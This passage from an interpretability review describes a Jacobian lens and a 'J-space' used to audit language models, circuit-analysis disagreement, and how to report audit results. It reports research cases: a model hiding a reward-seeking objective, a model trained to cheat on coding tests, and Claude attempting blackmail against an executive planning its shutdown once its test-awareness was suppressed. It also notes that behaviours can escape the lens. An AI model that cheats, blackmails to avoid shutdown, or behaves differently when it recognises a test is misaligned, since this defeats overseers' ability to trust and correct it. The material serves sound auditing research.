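The average covers many token positions in 1,000 text passages. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual output map gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The activation would typically make the model more likely to say the high-scoring words, immediately or later. The logit lens skips the multiplication by J(ℓ), so it assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer.

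When a model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. Replacing the model's "spider" direction with its "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6.

Gurnee and colleagues call sparse combinations of these directions the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space had meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. About 25 directions were typically active at a time, and they explained at most 10% of the activations' variance. The small component described earlier, which largely controlled what the model reported, is the part of a concept vector that lies in this space.

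To see which abilities depend on the J-space, researchers removed the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice exam questions and find answers in a passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), overstates the procedure by describing it as deleting the J-space entirely, when it removed ten directions at a time from some of the layers.

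The J-space is more compact than most of the distributed representations described so far, but it spans many layers, whereas a single-layer SAE assumes that a representation sits in one. Only a few of the J-space's directions are active at once. An auditor who knows where it is can read it with little compute, but only for the concepts that the model represents there.

### What the Jacobian lens finds in misaligned models

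The lens gave promising results on the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had a hidden objective. At the start of the model's replies, the lens's top 25 words often included "reward" and "bias", even when the user asked "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word ever appeared in the top 25 for a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens missed both words at the same positions in the misaligned model, so an auditor using only the logit lens could have wrongly concluded that the objective left no trace there.

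In another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of replies to ordinary coding requests. These words were already common after training on synthetic documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so they could partly reflect the documents rather than an intention to cheat. The model from the auditing game had also learned from documents. AuditBench gives a further reason for caution, since activation-based tools helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour this way.

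A third experiment shows how the lens can help interpret a clean behavioural test. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 trials, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the share of trials in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. Recognising the test seems to have contributed to the clean result, although most trials still had no blackmail attempt after the removal.

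### What the lens misses

Some information influences a model's behaviour without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no number for the line length appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model was asked for the length of a line. In one example, replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where it broke lines.

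The model must therefore have another representation of line length that it can use without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could also operate without the J-space if training had reinforced it until it became automatic. They do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to make a model safe.

The lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so it can show "prompt" and "injection" separately but has no single entry for "prompt injection". It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a readout containing "user", "deceive" and "assistant" would not reveal who was deceiving whom. Researchers can't make sense of some readouts, and readouts from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The noise could mean that those layers contain nothing to read or that the lens can't read what they contain.

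Anthropic invited experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability to comment on the work. It also released code and a demonstration on open models, which matters because the main experiments all used Claude models.

### Circuit evidence that depends on the analyst

Even when a method locates a behavior in one part of a model, another analyst may locate it elsewhere. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts using the same model and software would give a regulator the same explanation. The test case was again GPT-2 small choosing between two names.

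Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including how to ablate edges, how to score a circuit and how many edges to keep. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement that gave its main layers and its size. The two most common statements were:

| Main layers | Size | Share of circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Distributed | 41.1% |
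| Late | Sparse | 28.5% |

Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. Using the same performance score for every circuit reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the main layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs. Random circuits differed in 38.2% of pairs on the same measure, so the method finds some real structure.

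The figure of 73.2% probably overstates how often careful analysts would disagree. About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits selected the right name about 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Most analysts would not report such a circuit. All the circuits with at least 5,000 edges yielded the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size. The study also covers only one small model and one task.

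Mahale proposes that analysts declare which settings they consider defensible and report what share of those settings supports the most common statement. These circuits reached 41.1%, while the study's most lenient threshold was 80%. The rule would be more useful if it also required a minimum accuracy, because otherwise inaccurate circuits count as much as accurate ones.

### Reporting what a search could have found

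A report should state where each method assumes a representation lies, including the layers, token positions, units and prompts it covers. For AuditBench's SAE tool, a null result means that, across 50 general prompts, no position in layer 50 had a coherent group of highly active latents whose labels pointed to the concern. This is a much narrower claim than "the model does not represent the concern". A report on a circuit should also state how its proposed location changes under other reasonable settings.

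If a method does find a place, the auditor should test its complement, which is everything outside that place. The isolation audit of image classifiers did this by encoding each part without the rest of the image. Gurnee and colleagues provide a good example in language models. They took vectors for the unspoken steps in two-step questions and separated the part of each vector in the J-space from the remainder. They then exchanged each part for the corresponding part of another concept's vector:

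| Part exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

Testing only the J-space part would have missed the remainder's effect. Later layers mostly wrote the concept back into the J-space, so testing the remainder without holding the J-space fixed would have wrongly suggested that more than a quarter of the answers could change without the J-space.

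Complement tests measure a specified behaviour or concept, so they can't rule out one that nobody has observed. For that, auditors need to plant signals and check whether their methods find them. Some of these signals should be non-local, since testing only local ones can give false confidence. In the earlier shortcut experiments, for example, attribution maps identified a hospital tag reasonably well but largely missed a blurred background.

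A version of AuditBench could test locality by using pairs of models that show the same behaviour equally strongly, one with a local representation of it and the other with a distributed one. Researchers might try to create such a pair by fine-tuning one layer in the first model and all layers in the second. They would still need complement tests to check the result, because a change to one layer can alter the activations in every later layer. They should also include models without planted behaviour to measure false alarms, and record separately whether the tool produced useful evidence and whether the investigator understood it.

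Auditors should report detection rates for each kind of signal, because an average can hide large differences. Using chat alone, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but its tendency to defer to users who were wrong in only 17. Ten failed searches would therefore be strong evidence against the first behaviour but weaker evidence against the second.

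The number of different behaviours matters more than the number of runs. AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools but only 14 behaviours. If a tool found all 14 every time, an auditor could say with 95% confidence only that it detects more than about 81% of such behaviours, since a tool with that detection rate would find 14 out of 14 about 5% of the time. This bound also assumes that the planted behaviours are a random sample of the kind the auditor is worried about. If the behaviours that worry the auditor are more distributed than any of the planted ones, the true detection rate could be much lower.
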